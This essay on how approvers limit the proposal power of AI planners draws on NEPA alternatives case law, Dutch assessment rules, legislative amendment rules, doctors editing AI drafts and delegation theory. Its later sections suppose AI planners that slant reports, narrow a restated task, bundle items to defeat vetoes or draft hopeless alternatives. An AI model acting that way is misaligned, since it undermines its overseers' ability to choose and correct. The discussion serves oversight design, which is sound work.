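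When a company applies for a federal permit, the company is the planner and the agency is the approver. When an agency proposes its own project, it drafts the options and chooses among them, and the public can only comment, appeal or sue. In both cases, someone who favours one plan usually plays a large part in drafting the alternatives.

### From a purpose to a decision

Suppose a state asks a federal agency to fund a bypass around a town. The agency starts with a statement of purpose and need, such as reducing delays on the main street. It then identifies a reasonable range of alternatives that would serve that purpose, perhaps two bypass routes, a wider main street and a better bus service. It also describes the no-action alternative, which is what would happen if it funded nothing. It compares the effects of all the options in a draft, invites comments, publishes a final version and records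 its decision.

The agency does not have to choose the least harmful option. Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction*, explain that compliance depends on how well the agency investigated, and that the agency may decide other values outweigh the environmental costs. They add that the deciding official can combine parts of several options, as long as the result falls within the range studied. In the road budget, such an official who received options of 10 and 50 per cent for new roads could choose 30, her ideal, even though nobody had drafted it. An approver with the same ideal who was limited to the listed options would have to take 10 or 50, each 20 points away from it.

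The no-action alternative describes the reversion outcome in writing. For a proposed bypass, that outcome is no bypass. For land an agency already manages, it is usually the present policy, which may itself allow drilling or grazing. A smaller project may not need a full impact statement, but the Transportation Research Board (2019) notes that a separate part of the Act still requires agencies to study alternatives when a proposal involves unresolved conflicts over the use of resources.

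### Who writes the purpose

An option counts as reasonable only if it would serve the stated purpose. A better bus service qualifies if the purpose is to reduce delays on the main street, but not if the purpose is to build a road around the town. In the second case, the agency can leave the bus service out without saying anything false. Three decisions by federal appeals courts show how hard it is to keep agencies from excluding options this way.

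In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), a cargo airline wanted to move its hub from Fort Wayne, Indiana, to Toledo, Ohio, and Toledo needed federal approval to expand its airport. The Federal Aviation Administration studied only two options in detail: approving the expansion and doing nothing. Local opponents argued that it should also have studied expanding the airline's operations at Fort Wayne. The court disagreed because it accepted that the agency's goal was to help Toledo launch a cargo hub, which expansion at Fort Wayne could not do. But Clarence Thomas, who wrote the opinion before he joined the Supreme Court, warned agencies against defining a goal so narrowly that only one option could meet it. Judge James Buckley dissented in part, objecting that the agency had accepted the airline's choice of Toledo too readily.

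*Simmons v. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997) reached the opposite conclusion. The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply water to itself and a neighbouring water district. The Corps defined the project's purpose as supplying both from a single source, which excluded any plan that gave each its own source. The court held that the Corps should have asked whether a single source was necessary. The court reasoned that an agency could otherwise avoid the Act entirely by defining a project's purpose so narrowly that no competing option could meet it.

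In *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Bureau of Land Management* (2010), a company wanted a land exchange so that it could turn a disused mine near Joshua Tree National Park into a landfill. Three of the four goals in the Bureau's purpose statement were the company's own, such as finding a profitable use for material left over from mining. Every option the Bureau studied in detail, except taking no action, involved some form of landfill. The court found the purpose statement too narrow.

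Thomas's opinion treats the applicant's goal as a reasonable starting point, while the other two decisions require the agency to examine it. Neither approach gives an agency a clear test to apply before it states its purpose. A very broad goal also causes trouble, because an agency can't list every way to "improve transport". *A review of recent NEPA alternatives analysis case law*, which covers ten years of appeals-court decisions, describes considerable confusion, more than 20 years after the rules appeared, about what a lawful analysis of alternatives requires.

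### The law since 2023

The statute, as printed in the 2015 U.S. Code, required an impact statement to cover "alternatives to the proposed action". Congress amended it in 2023, and the current text on GovInfo requires a reasonable range of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and "meet the purpose and need of the proposal". The statute therefore doesn't require the statement to cover an option that misses the stated purpose, so whoever writes that purpose has more control than before. The amendments also let a project's sponsor prepare the statement under the agency's supervision, but the agency must evaluate it independently and take responsibility for it.

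Until recently, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, set detailed regulations for how all agencies carried out the Act. According to Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026), an appeals court said in *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA* (2024) that the council had no authority to issue binding rules, and President Trump directed it in January 2025 to rescind its regulations. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) removed them from 11 April 2025, and a final rule of 8 January 2026 adopted the removal without changes.

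The law firm Pillsbury says agencies' own procedures are now the main framework. Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026) reports that the council has given agencies non-binding guidance and a template for those procedures. The change is awkward for agencies that had relied on the council's rules. The Interior Department, for example, wrote its 2008 regulations to supplement them, according to a rule text reposted by IHMM, a professional body for people who handle hazardous materials.

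In May 2025, the Supreme Court also limited what judges may demand of agencies, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) reports that the Court held 8–0 that the lower court had not given the agency enough deference. The law firm Linklaters notes in *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA* that this deference extends to the choice of alternatives, provided that the agency stays within a "broad zone of reasonableness". The dispute was about the railway's indirect effects, so the Court did not decide how narrowly an agency may define a project's purpose. But judges will probably now defer more to the agency when a challenger relies on *Simmons*.

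### Did the alternatives change the choice?

The US Forest Service has to consider alternatives when it plans to sell timber. Kaiser (2006), in *The national environmental policy act's influence on USDA forest service decision-making, 1974–1996*, studied 118 of its projects, which contained 568 options in total. The agency chose its original proposal in 45 per cent of the projects.

| Timber projects | Number | Agency chose its original proposal |
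|---|---|---|
| All | 118 | 45% |
| Four options or fewer | 56 | 70% |
| More than four options | 62 | 23% |
| Shorter environmental assessment | 75 | 59% |
| Full impact statement | 43 | 21% |
| Nobody appealed | 64 | 55% |
| Somebody appealed | 54 | 33% |

These figures support requiring alternatives less strongly than they appear to. Part of the effect of longer lists is arithmetic, since an agency that chose at random would keep its original proposal one time in three with three options and one time in six with six. Controversial projects probably also attracted more options, more documentation and more appeals, and the agency might have revised those projects anyway.

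Kaiser doubts that the changes amounted to much. On average, the proposed harvest was 89 per cent of the largest considered for the same project, and the chosen harvest was 80 per cent. But the average harvest fell by 7.6 per cent between proposal and choice in projects with a short assessment, and by 8.5 per cent in those with a full statement. If public scrutiny were driving the change, one would expect a bigger difference between the two. Kaiser concludes that the agency allowed for objections when it wrote the proposal and mostly ended up with what it had wanted.

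In the road budget, for example, suppose a planner that can get 50 per cent approved labels 58 as its proposal and lists 50 as an alternative. The approver picks 50. The record shows that she rejected the planner's recommendation and chose a more moderate plan, although she would have received 50 anyway. Counting how often approvers depart from the recommendation could therefore make a useless menu look influential.

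Kaiser looked for a crude version of this tactic, in which the agency proposed an inflated harvest so that it could reduce it later. In that case, proposals with bigger harvests should have been much less likely to survive. But the correlation between harvest size and survival was only −0.14, compared with −0.42 for document length, so simple inflation does not explain most of the changes. The chosen plans also spread the logging more thinly over a larger area and avoided roadless land more often than the proposals did. These changes may be improvements that came from studying the alternatives, but they could equally be concessions the agency had planned from the start. Kaiser could not fully separate the two explanations with the data.

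The Forest Service also seems to have learned what objectors would put up with. The share of its decisions that drew an appeal rose from 30 per cent in 1974–1986 to 51 per cent in 1992–1996, while the share of those appeals it lost fell from 57 to 20 per cent. The trend is weak evidence, because only seven appeals date from the first period and the agency itself heard the first round. Still, the pattern resembles a planner that studies past refusals and changes its proposals just enough to avoid another.

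Studies of oil and gas development are more encouraging. Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, examined impact statements for drilling projects in a four-state region. The final decisions did substantially less environmental harm than the original proposals would have, and the reductions were larger where the agency considered more alternatives. Most of the improvement came between the draft and final statements, after outsiders saw the draft. But a company that expects cuts can ask for more wells than it needs, which would make the reductions look larger than they are.

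Their later study, of 16 plans for managing federal land in Colorado, Montana, Utah and Wyoming, avoids this problem by comparing each approved plan with the no-action alternative, which keeps the existing rules. A proposer cannot exaggerate those rules by asking for more. The approved plans applied significantly more protective restrictions, without a significant change in the number of jobs or the pace of drilling. However, the agency was revising these plans partly because the old ones needed updating, and other environmental laws were also pushing it towards stricter rules. The study tested 14 measures on a small sample, and an environmental group partly funded it, though the funders had no part in its design or analysis.

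Evidence from outside the United States doesn't separate the effect of considering alternatives from that of assessment as a whole. In figures compiled by Cashmore, a 1996 study rated assessment as very influential in 23 per cent of decisions to grant consent and moderately influential in another 46 per cent. It was very influential in redesigning the proposal in only 14 per cent. A 1993 study found major design changes in 11 per cent of cases and minor ones in 47 per cent. Small improvements to the favoured plan seem to be more common than switches to a different one.

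Critics have long complained that agencies include some alternatives only to reject them. Steinemann (2001), in *Improving alternatives for environmental impact assessment*, argues that much of the problem arises before the formal comparison begins. Agencies often overlook better options or drop them informally, and the public tends to be involved too late to influence which options are developed. A careful comparison cannot correct this, because it covers only the options that remain.

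One road project suggests that an outside proposal can expose a weak study even if nobody adopts it. According to the campaign group NRDC's *Why Is the National Environmental Policy Act So Important?*, the Federal Highway Administration's first study of a bypass near the Hoover Dam considered too few options. The project's manager later admitted that his agency had dismissed some alternatives too quickly. His team then more thoroughly researched an option that environmental groups had proposed and added features that members of the public had suggested.

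### Europe's basic duty and the Dutch additions

The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment dates from 1985. Since its revision in 2014, it has required developers to describe the reasonable alternatives they studied and give the main reasons for their choice, including a comparison of environmental effects. Developers must also outline how the environment would probably change without the project. The duty covers alternatives the developer has studied, so a developer that seriously considered only one route may have little to describe.

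The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in *Holohan* (2018), a dispute over a road scheme in Kilkenny, Ireland. It held that a developer must report the environmental effects of every main alternative it studied, even one it rejected early. The ruling makes it harder for a developer to hide a discarded option, but doesn't make it think of a better one.

Dutch law used to go further. From 1987, a report had to include the most environmentally friendly alternative, and an independent body of experts, the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment, had to review the report. In its account of 25 years of this system, the Commission (2012) writes that supporters valued the duty to include this alternative because it forced developers to work out the best course for the environment, while opponents considered it red tape. The Netherlands dropped the duty in July 2010 but kept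 a requirement for realistic, environmentally attractive alternatives.

A rule of this kind has an advantage over a simple demand for three options, because a proposer cannot satisfy it with three versions of its favourite. But the greenest option may be too far in the other direction. In the road budget, it might put nothing into new roads. That would be 30 points from the approver's ideal, so she would still choose the plan at 50, which is closer. She would gain more if the proposer had to draft the best plan for her own stated priorities, or if she could choose something between the two extremes.

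Consultants usually write the reports for the developer or public authority behind the project. The commission only advises on whether the information is good enough, and it takes no part in the decision. As of 2014, an authority also had to state in its written decision how it had taken account of the alternatives and the commission's advice, according to EUFJE, a forum of European judges who deal with environmental law. The authority could still reject the advice.

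After the 2010 reform made some reviews optional, authorities kept asking for them, and voluntary requests produced 40 per cent of the commission's advisory reports in 2011. This suggests that authorities found the advice useful, though some may have wanted protection from criticism. The commission also cites research finding that assessment led to more environmentally friendly decisions. But the commission is describing its own record, and the research does not show how much of the benefit came from the commission, the greenest alternative or the public hearings. A new Environment and Planning Act replaced the Dutch legislation in 2024.

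### What an approver of AI plans could borrow

An organisation could require every plan to come with an account of what happens if the approver refuses it. The amended American statute is a poor model because its clause on the no-action alternative mentions only the negative environmental effects of not going ahead. Suppose the approver of the road budget reads only about the harm a refusal would do and comes to believe that refusing would leave nothing for new roads. She would then accept anything up to 60 per cent, so the planner would submit 60 instead of 50. Because a refusal would actually leave 10 per cent, she would be approving a plan 10 points worse for her than refusing. A fair account would also cover what refusing would save, and somebody other than the planner should write it or at least check it. It also needs regular updating, because the fallback can get worse over time.

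The approver should also write the purpose, for the reason shown in *Simmons*. If she writes "reduce delays on the main street by a quarter" instead of "plan a bypass", the planner can still suggest buses. She should then check that the planner has kept to her wording. AI systems often restate a task before they start work, and changing "reduce delays" to "add road capacity" would exclude the same options as a badly written purpose.

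At least one option should come from someone who does not share the planner's objective. In the road budget, suppose a member of staff drafts a plan that puts 18 per cent into new roads, which is 12 points from the approver's ideal. If the planner takes this plan into account, the most it can get accepted falls from 50 to 42, even if the approver never chooses the staff plan. If the planner has no information about the staff plan and submits 50, the approver can choose 18 instead. The outside draft works like a better fallback, and it can help the approver without being excellent.

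For this to work, the draft has to be one the organisation could carry out, and someone other than the planner should compare it with the planner's own. The approver should also ask for an outside option early, because asking after reading a polished plan will probably produce a variation on that plan. Steinemann similarly complains that the public arrives too late. According to the commission, a Dutch government think tank concluded in 2008 that slow decisions came mainly from failing to explore a broad range of solutions at the start.

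### Enforcement and the cost of more options

NEPA depends heavily on people outside the agency who can read its documents and take it to court. Kaiser cites a count of 134 environmental and planning suits against the Forest Service between 1971 and 1992, and the agency won 58 per cent of them. Losing a case is expensive, and so is the delay while it continues, so agencies have a reason to take alternatives seriously before anybody sues. Opponents can also use lawsuits to obstruct good projects. An article published by the Cato Institute argues that lower courts turned a purely procedural duty into a weapon against major infrastructure, and notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled for a challenger under the Act.

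Most AI-drafted plans would have no such outsiders. A company's planner may produce hundreds of plans a week that nobody outside the company sees, and a two-year lawsuit would come too late to stop a decision that took effect in an afternoon. People harmed by a plan may be able to sue over the harm, but they usually have no right to demand that the company consider another option first.

The software that delivers plans could enforce part of the rule by showing approvers only plans that include a described fallback and an option from a second source. It could not easily detect whether the planner had deliberately made that option unattractive. To check for this, an organisation might copy the Dutch commission and have independent reviewers examine a random sample of plans, and require the approver to answer their criticisms in writing. Making this voluntary would be risky. Practitioners surveyed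 in Flanders, the Netherlands, Britain and Denmark identified the legal requirement as the main reason environmental assessment works, according to *The effectiveness of environmental assessment in Flanders*.

The usual objection to requiring alternatives is the work involved. The 2023 amendments addressed it by setting deadlines and a general limit of 150 pages for an impact statement. AI drafting weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Suppose each option takes a person 40 hours to draft and an approver 10 hours to check. Five options then take 250 hours. If an AI system cuts the drafting to one hour per option, the total falls to 55 hours, but the approver still spends 50 hours checking. Traffic counts and wetland surveys also take as long as before.

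Fast drafting also makes it easier to comply with the rule in bad faith. A human team had to work for weeks on a serious alternative, and the work sometimes showed the team that its own proposal was worse. An AI planner can produce four detailed but hopeless alternatives in a minute. Fast drafting can also cause delays. Ruple and Capone found that when the Bureau of Land Management rushed its draft statements, it ran a higher risk of having to supplement them later, and the delays far outweighed the time it had saved. With AI drafting, the approver's time is the scarce resource, and she would do better to spend it on one option from an independent source than on another four from the planner.

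## Editing a plan or striking parts of it

An approver with an amendment right can change a plan before accepting it. In the road budget, where refusal would leave the share for new roads at 10 per cent, she changes the planner's 50 per cent to 30, her ideal. She would also cut a plan for 60 to 30 if refusal left nothing for new roads. She could raise a plan for 20 to 30 as well, which she could never do with only a veto. If she knows what she wants and editing takes her no effort, the planner has no proposal power.

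She also has no reason left to hide her preferences, since telling the planner that she wants 30 no longer hurts her and may save her from having to make the change herself.

In practice, changing one figure takes a second, but revising the projects, contracts and dates to match it might take days. If she would rather be 8 points from her ideal than do that work, she will accept 38, and the planner will submit 38. The planner can move the plan away from her ideal by as much as she will accept to avoid editing, or by the distance from her ideal to the fallback, whichever is smaller. Here those are 8 and 20 points. If the city's staff lose the skill to revise a plan, the first figure may rise above the second, and her right to edit will then protect her no better than her right to refuse.

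### Why a legislature might give up its right to amend

In the US House of Representatives, an open rule lets members offer amendments to a bill and a closed rule forbids them. Cameron and McCarty give a committee's bill under a closed rule as an example of a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Gilligan and Krehbiel argued in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (1987) that a chamber might agree to such a rule because restricting amendments can encourage the committee to gather information, and the chamber may gain enough from better-informed policy to make up for the committee's slant.

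The road budget can illustrate this. Suppose the approver's ideal share for new roads depends on traffic growth and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent. A human expert can find it by doing a study, but he always wants the share to be 2 percentage points higher than she does. Refusing would be far worse for her than accepting a share that is 2 points too high.

| | Approver's average distance from her ideal | Expert's average distance from his |
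|---|---|---|
| No study, and she chooses 30 | 15 | 15 |
| He does the study and she edits freely | 5 | 5 |
| He does the study and she cannot edit | 2 | 0 |

If she cannot edit, he submits his own ideal, which is 2 points above hers. If she can edit, he has a reason to exaggerate. If she believed his exact figures, he would report her ideal as 2 points higher than it is. She would allow for that, and he would then exaggerate further, so she cannot rely on any exact figure. In the standard economic model of reports that nobody can verify, the most he can credibly tell her is which of four ranges contains her ideal: 0 to 3, 3 to 14, 14 to 33 or 33 to 60. She chooses the middle of that range, which is about 5 points from her ideal on average.

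The study therefore brings the outcome 15 points closer to the expert's ideal if she cannot edit, but only about 10 points closer if she can. If he dislikes the work as much as he would dislike an outcome 12 points further from his ideal, he does it only when she gives up editing. She then ends up 2 points from her ideal instead of 15.

But her promise has to bind her. When a plan for 42 per cent arrives, she will realise that her own ideal is 40 and want to change the plan. If he expects her to do that, he will go back to exaggerating. A legislature can commit itself by voting for a closed rule before debate begins, but an approver who can still edit the plan has made no such commitment.

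### How much of this applies to an AI planner

The argument about effort mostly does not apply to a planner that works whenever someone prompts it, but the argument about sharing information might. If training rewards a planner according to the plan left after editing, the planner could gain by slanting its reports, just as the expert does. The approver would then be 5 points off with editing and 2 without it, even if the study took the planner no effort.

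But the closed rule looks good in this example because the two sides almost agree. If the planner wanted 20 points more than the approver, she would be 20 points off whenever she gave up editing. She could do better by ignoring its reports and choosing 30, which leaves her 15 points off on average. That average does not depend on what the planner wants, which is an advantage for an approver who cannot tell how far its aims differ from hers. She could also ask for the traffic counts themselves, an option that Gilligan and Krehbiel's argument leaves out. If she can work out the right share from those, she can edit the plan to exactly what she wants.

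Evidence from Congress does not clearly support the idea that legislatures restrict amendments to reward expertise. Diermeier, Prato and Vlaicu describe a rival account in which committees with extreme views use these restrictions to protect deals that benefit them at the expense of good policy. Party politics is another explanation. Bloomberg Government's *Influence shrinks as House limits members power to change bills* reports that the committee that sets the terms of debate has allowed essentially no open rules for a decade, under speakers from both parties. Leaders wanted to pass bills through a closely divided chamber without lengthy negotiations, which has little to do with encouraging expertise.

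Structured rules fall between open and closed rules, and under them the leadership's allies decide which amendments members may offer. *The Cost of Majority‐Party Bias* reports mixed results on these rules, but finds signs that moderate members of the majority party often win concessions through amendments in return for supporting the leadership's control of the agenda. This suggests that even a limited right to amend can pull a proposal towards the middle. But the moderates had votes the leadership needed. An approver who may edit only the fields a planner leaves open has less reason to expect concessions if refusing the plan would hurt her badly.

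### Striking out one part

A line-item veto lets an approver strike parts of a plan and accept the rest. Suppose a plan contains a bypass worth 10 to her, a new junction worth −4 and a visitor centre worth −3. If she can only accept or refuse the whole plan, she accepts it for a total of 3. If she can strike the junction and the visitor centre, she gets 10.

This assumes that the parts are separable, meaning that each one's value doesn't depend on which others she keeps. But drivers may need the junction to reach the bypass. Suppose the bypass is worth only 2 without the junction.

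| What she strikes | Result if the parts are separable | Result if the bypass needs the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| The junction | 7 | −1 |
| The visitor centre | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 10 | 2 |
| The whole plan | 0 | 0 |

If the bypass needs the junction, striking both parts she dislikes leaves her with 2, which is worse than accepting everything. Her best choice is to strike only the visitor centre. To find it, she has to compare combinations of parts as well as judge each one. A plan with 20 separable parts requires 20 judgments, but if any part might depend on any other, there are more than a million combinations.

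A planner that decides what counts as an item can remove much of the value of a line-item veto by bundling. If it writes the visitor centre into the contract for the bypass, the two become a single item worth 7, and she can no longer get 10, even when the parts are separable. If it puts all three into one contract, she is back to accepting a total of 3. The same applies to the road budget. If the planner reaches 50 per cent with five projects of 10 points each, she can strike two and get 30. If it submits a single project that takes the whole 50, she can only accept or refuse it.

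Planners often have a legitimate reason to bundle parts of a plan. A coding agent may fix a bug and replace a software library in the same change because the fix needs the new library. The approver could ask for a second draft without the part she dislikes, which takes an AI planner minutes. If the new draft works nearly as well, the rest of the plan did not depend on that part. If it works badly, either the rest did depend on it or the planner made a poor attempt, so she may want someone else to try before she gives up on removing it.

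Most American states give their governors a line-item veto over spending bills. In a 1988 study of state budgets, the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin found that the veto made little difference to the size of budgets in the long run, although it could matter when the governor and the legislature were politically opposed. That exception fits the theory, since a governor who agrees with the legislature has little to strike. The small overall effect could mean that legislators learned to bundle spending items, or that governors used the threat of a cut to change what the money was for, which would not show up in total spending.

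### What doctors do with AI drafts

Some of the best evidence on how people edit AI drafts comes from medicine. Hospitals have begun using AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor can then edit, send or discard. In a 2025 study, Biro and colleagues gave primary care doctors drafts that included planted errors. According to the medical reference service Epocrates, the doctors sent between 35 and 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

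These figures imply that the doctors edited roughly a quarter of the faulty drafts and still left the error in place. Anyone measuring oversight by the number of edits would have counted those messages as reviewed. The study was small. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to address the errors adequately, which suggests that about 20 took part. Three quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe.

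An earlier experiment shows how far a draft can change what doctors tell patients. In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer doctors in Boston answered messages from imaginary patients. They first wrote replies themselves, then edited drafts by GPT-4, now an old model, until the drafts were fit to send. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160.

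What the replies recommended matters more than their length. GPT-4's drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell a patient to come in or to say what the doctor would do next, and more likely to offer general education and advice on self-care. The edited replies were much closer in content to the drafts than to those doctors wrote unaided. The doctors judged that 7.1 per cent of the drafts they assessed risked severe harm if sent unedited, mostly because GPT-4 had misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the case was.

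The doctors also agreed with one another more when they edited. Their agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues suggest that patients may benefit from more consistent and informative replies, but that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using its wording to express their own. The second possibility is a problem for an organisation that relies on several approvers to catch one another's mistakes, because people who edit the same draft may no longer provide independent opinions.

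The experiment required doctors to work from the draft, but in a clinic they can ignore it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that in live pilots few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 health professionals in New York, use of the drafts was 19.4 per cent. That figure is hard to interpret because the system also drafted replies to the 80 per cent of messages that nobody answered.

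*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at a hospital outside the English-speaking world were more willing to start from the draft, and did so in 58 per cent of cases. Those who kept more than a tenth of the draft kept about 86 per cent of it. They wrote their replies faster but spent longer reading, so they saved no time overall.

These clinicians presumably kept the drafts that were already good, so the 86 per cent figure does not show that they were careless. A doctor whose usual reply is 34 words long loses perhaps a minute by discarding a bad draft and starting again, while the approver of a road budget might lose six weeks. People who edit long plans will therefore probably keep drafts that a doctor would throw away.

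Newer drafts seem to need less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of expected editing effort, drafts from the tool built into Epic, a widely used record system, averaged 2.38. Drafts from the institution's own systems, based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1.46 and 1.41. These ratings are impressions, and the researchers measured neither editing time nor safety.

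Researchers at Dartmouth reached a less favourable conclusion after comparing AI drafts with doctors' replies in 146,000 conversations. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. The researchers inferred the extra work for doctors from how far the drafts differed from what doctors would write. That may overstate the work, because a doctor can send a good draft as it is even if she would have worded it differently.

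### What agent products let approvers change

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) catalogues 21 AI agent products as of April 2026, based on public documentation. Fifteen pause during the work to ask for approval, but they differ in what the approver can do at that point.

| Choices open to the approver | Examples |
|---|---|
| Allow or deny | ChatGPT's Actions |
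| Allow, deny, or always allow | Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, Manus |
| Approve, edit or reject | LangChain |
| Approve, with comments or changes | Devin's plan reviews, Microsoft's Agent Framework |
| Allow, warn, ask for further authorisation, or deny | Cursor's settings for administrators |

The second arrangement is the most common. It adds an "always allow" option to a plain veto, which gives the agent more freedom but doesn't help the approver change what it proposes. Each time she uses it, she gives up the chance to refuse similar actions later. Wang and colleagues credit only two products with supporting any way to narrow permissions again.

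LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, comes closest to giving the approver a true right to amend single actions. If an agent proposes to refund a customer 500 dollars, the approver can change the amount to 50 and approve the refund. This corrects one action, but the agent may have planned its later steps around the original amount. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve its plan before it starts and the finished code at the end, and lets the user comment on the plan. Claude Code is in the second row because of its prompts for single actions, not its plan mode.

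The display limits what an approver can sensibly edit. Wang and colleagues observe that the most informative displays, such as a marked-up comparison of old and new code, tend to accompany the less common kinds of approval. Everyday prompts often show a single raw command. An approver who sees only that command may know it is wrong but not what should replace it, so she will find it easier to deny the command than to correct it.

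### Which rights people use

Wang and colleagues give no figures on how often people use the buttons a product offers. The best evidence from elsewhere is about rejecting and redirecting. Claude Code's users reject many plans and sometimes interrupt the agent to correct it, and clinicians often ignore a draft and write their own reply. This suggests that people do send work back or start again when doing so takes little effort. There is much less evidence that they rewrite a long plan by hand, and the planted errors show that even people who do edit may miss what matters.

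To test how much proposal power a planner keeps when an approver can edit its plans, an organisation could borrow from Chen and colleagues' design. It would occasionally ask an approver to draft her own plan before seeing the planner's, then let her edit the planner's version as usual. If her own drafts put about 30 per cent of the budget into new roads and her edited versions put in 48, the planner has kept most of its proposal power despite her right to amend. She may have changed her mind because of something she learned from the planner, so somebody should ask her what it was. If she cannot name a fact that justifies the extra 18 points, she more likely corrected the wording and left the budget alone.

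## Goals and constraints written before the plan

An approver can also limit a plan before the planner drafts it. In the road budget, the approver wants 30 per cent spent on new roads, and a refusal leaves the share at 10. A planner that favours 60 can get 50 approved. If the city first adopts a rule that the share may not exceed 40, the planner submits 40, the closest it can now get to 60. The approver ends up 10 points from her ideal instead of 20. She would get the same result if she approved the plan without reading it, as long as something other than the planner checks the share.

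The cap also works when the fallback gets worse. It would keep the share at 40 even if refusing the plan left nothing for new roads.

But she must not be able to waive the cap too easily. If the planner submits 50 anyway and the only alternative is 10, she will want to make an exception. Software that rejects any plan above 40, or a rule that only the full council can change, prevents her from making one on her own.

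### How much room to leave

If the approver were certain that 30 was right, she could set the cap at 30 and get exactly that. She has a reason to leave more room only if the planner knows something she doesn't. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1977. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) describes and extends his model, in which a principal sets the permitted decisions and a better-informed agent with somewhat different preferences picks one. A wide range makes more use of the agent's knowledge but also lets him pursue his own preferences.

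Suppose again that the approver's ideal share depends on traffic growth and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent. The planner can work out her ideal but always wants a share that is a fixed number of points higher. The best cap equals her average ideal in the cases where the cap restricts the planner. If the planner wants 20 points more than she does, a cap of 40 restricts it whenever her ideal is above 20. Her ideal averages 40 in those cases, so 40 is the best cap.

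| How much more the planner wants | Best cap | Average distance from her ideal with that cap | Distance if the planner chooses freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 58 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 10 points | 50 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 20 points | 40 | 13.3 | 20 |
| 30 points | 30 | 15 | 30 |

The cap tightens as the planner's and approver's interests diverge. At 30 points, the planner always picks the cap, so the approver does no better than if she had ignored the planner and chosen 30 herself.

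Holmström proved that such a range is the best rule in this setting if losses grow with the square of the distance. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek found that ranges remain best in more general settings when the two sides' preferences are aligned enough. Ball and Gao also report an exception that Melumad and Shibano found in 1991. If the gap between the two sides changes sharply with the facts, the principal may do better by permitting only two decisions.

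An approver may not know how far the AI planner's target is from her own. If she sets the cap at 58 and the planner's target is 20 points above hers, the result will be 16 points off on average, which is worse than if she ignored the planner. If she sets the cap at 40 and the planner's target is only 2 points above hers, the result will be 4.6 points off on average, compared with 1.9 under a cap of 58.

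The planner's favourite share also has to change with the facts. A planner whose favourite share is 60 however much traffic grows will always choose the cap, so its choice reveals nothing about traffic. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, study an agent with fixed preferences like these. They find that if the principal is more risk-averse than the agent, she may do best by committing to keep the status quo in some cases, so that the agent gains less from misreporting the facts. In their one-dimensional case, she does this only when the facts pass a threshold.

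Ball and Gao show that a principal can sometimes also encourage an agent to do research by banning the decision it would make without that research. Suppose the planner wants 5 points more than the approver and would submit 35 without a traffic study. If the city bans shares between 30 and 40, an uninformed planner has to settle for 30 or 40, so it gains more from studying the traffic. Such a ban might be useful if a developer's training rewards quick answers, but it also rules out 35 when that is the right share.

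### Caps compared with vetoes

If the approver relies on the planner for the facts, keeping a veto can make its plans less informative. Suppose the planner aims for a share 10 points above her ideal, and a refusal leaves the share at 10. When her ideal is 15, the planner's target is 25. If it submits 25, she infers that her ideal is 15 and refuses, because 10 is closer to 15 than 25 is. If it submits 31, she infers that her ideal is 21 and accepts, because 31 is closer to 21 than 10 is. The planner therefore has the same incentive to exaggerate as the expert whose plan she could edit, and its plan no longer reveals her ideal.

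Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interests is extreme. Mylovanov (2005), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, restates the condition in a form that fits this example. With a fallback of 10, the approver does better letting the planner choose freely than keeping a veto, as long as the planner's ideal is no more than about 17 points above hers. Beyond that, the veto is better if she is not too averse to risk.

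A cap avoids the trouble because the planner gains nothing by exaggerating. In Mylovanov's model, a veto can't do better than the best set of permitted decisions, but it can do equally well if the fallback is right. Suppose the planner wants a share 20 points higher than the approver does, and a refusal would leave the share at 40. If the planner wants less than 40, it can propose exactly what it wants, and the approver will accept because refusing would leave the share even further above her ideal. If she refuses anything above 40, the result is the same as with a cap of 40. However, Mylovanov notes that the same veto can also produce other results, depending on what each side expects, while fixed limits often produce only one.

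Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* finds that a veto beats full delegation if low-quality projects are likely enough and the threat of refusal stops the agent from pursuing them. This holds however far apart the two sides' interests are. An AI planner that produces many poor drafts and discards those it expects the approver to refuse may be closer to Marino's case than to Dessein's. The approver can also avoid Dessein's problem by commissioning her own traffic count.

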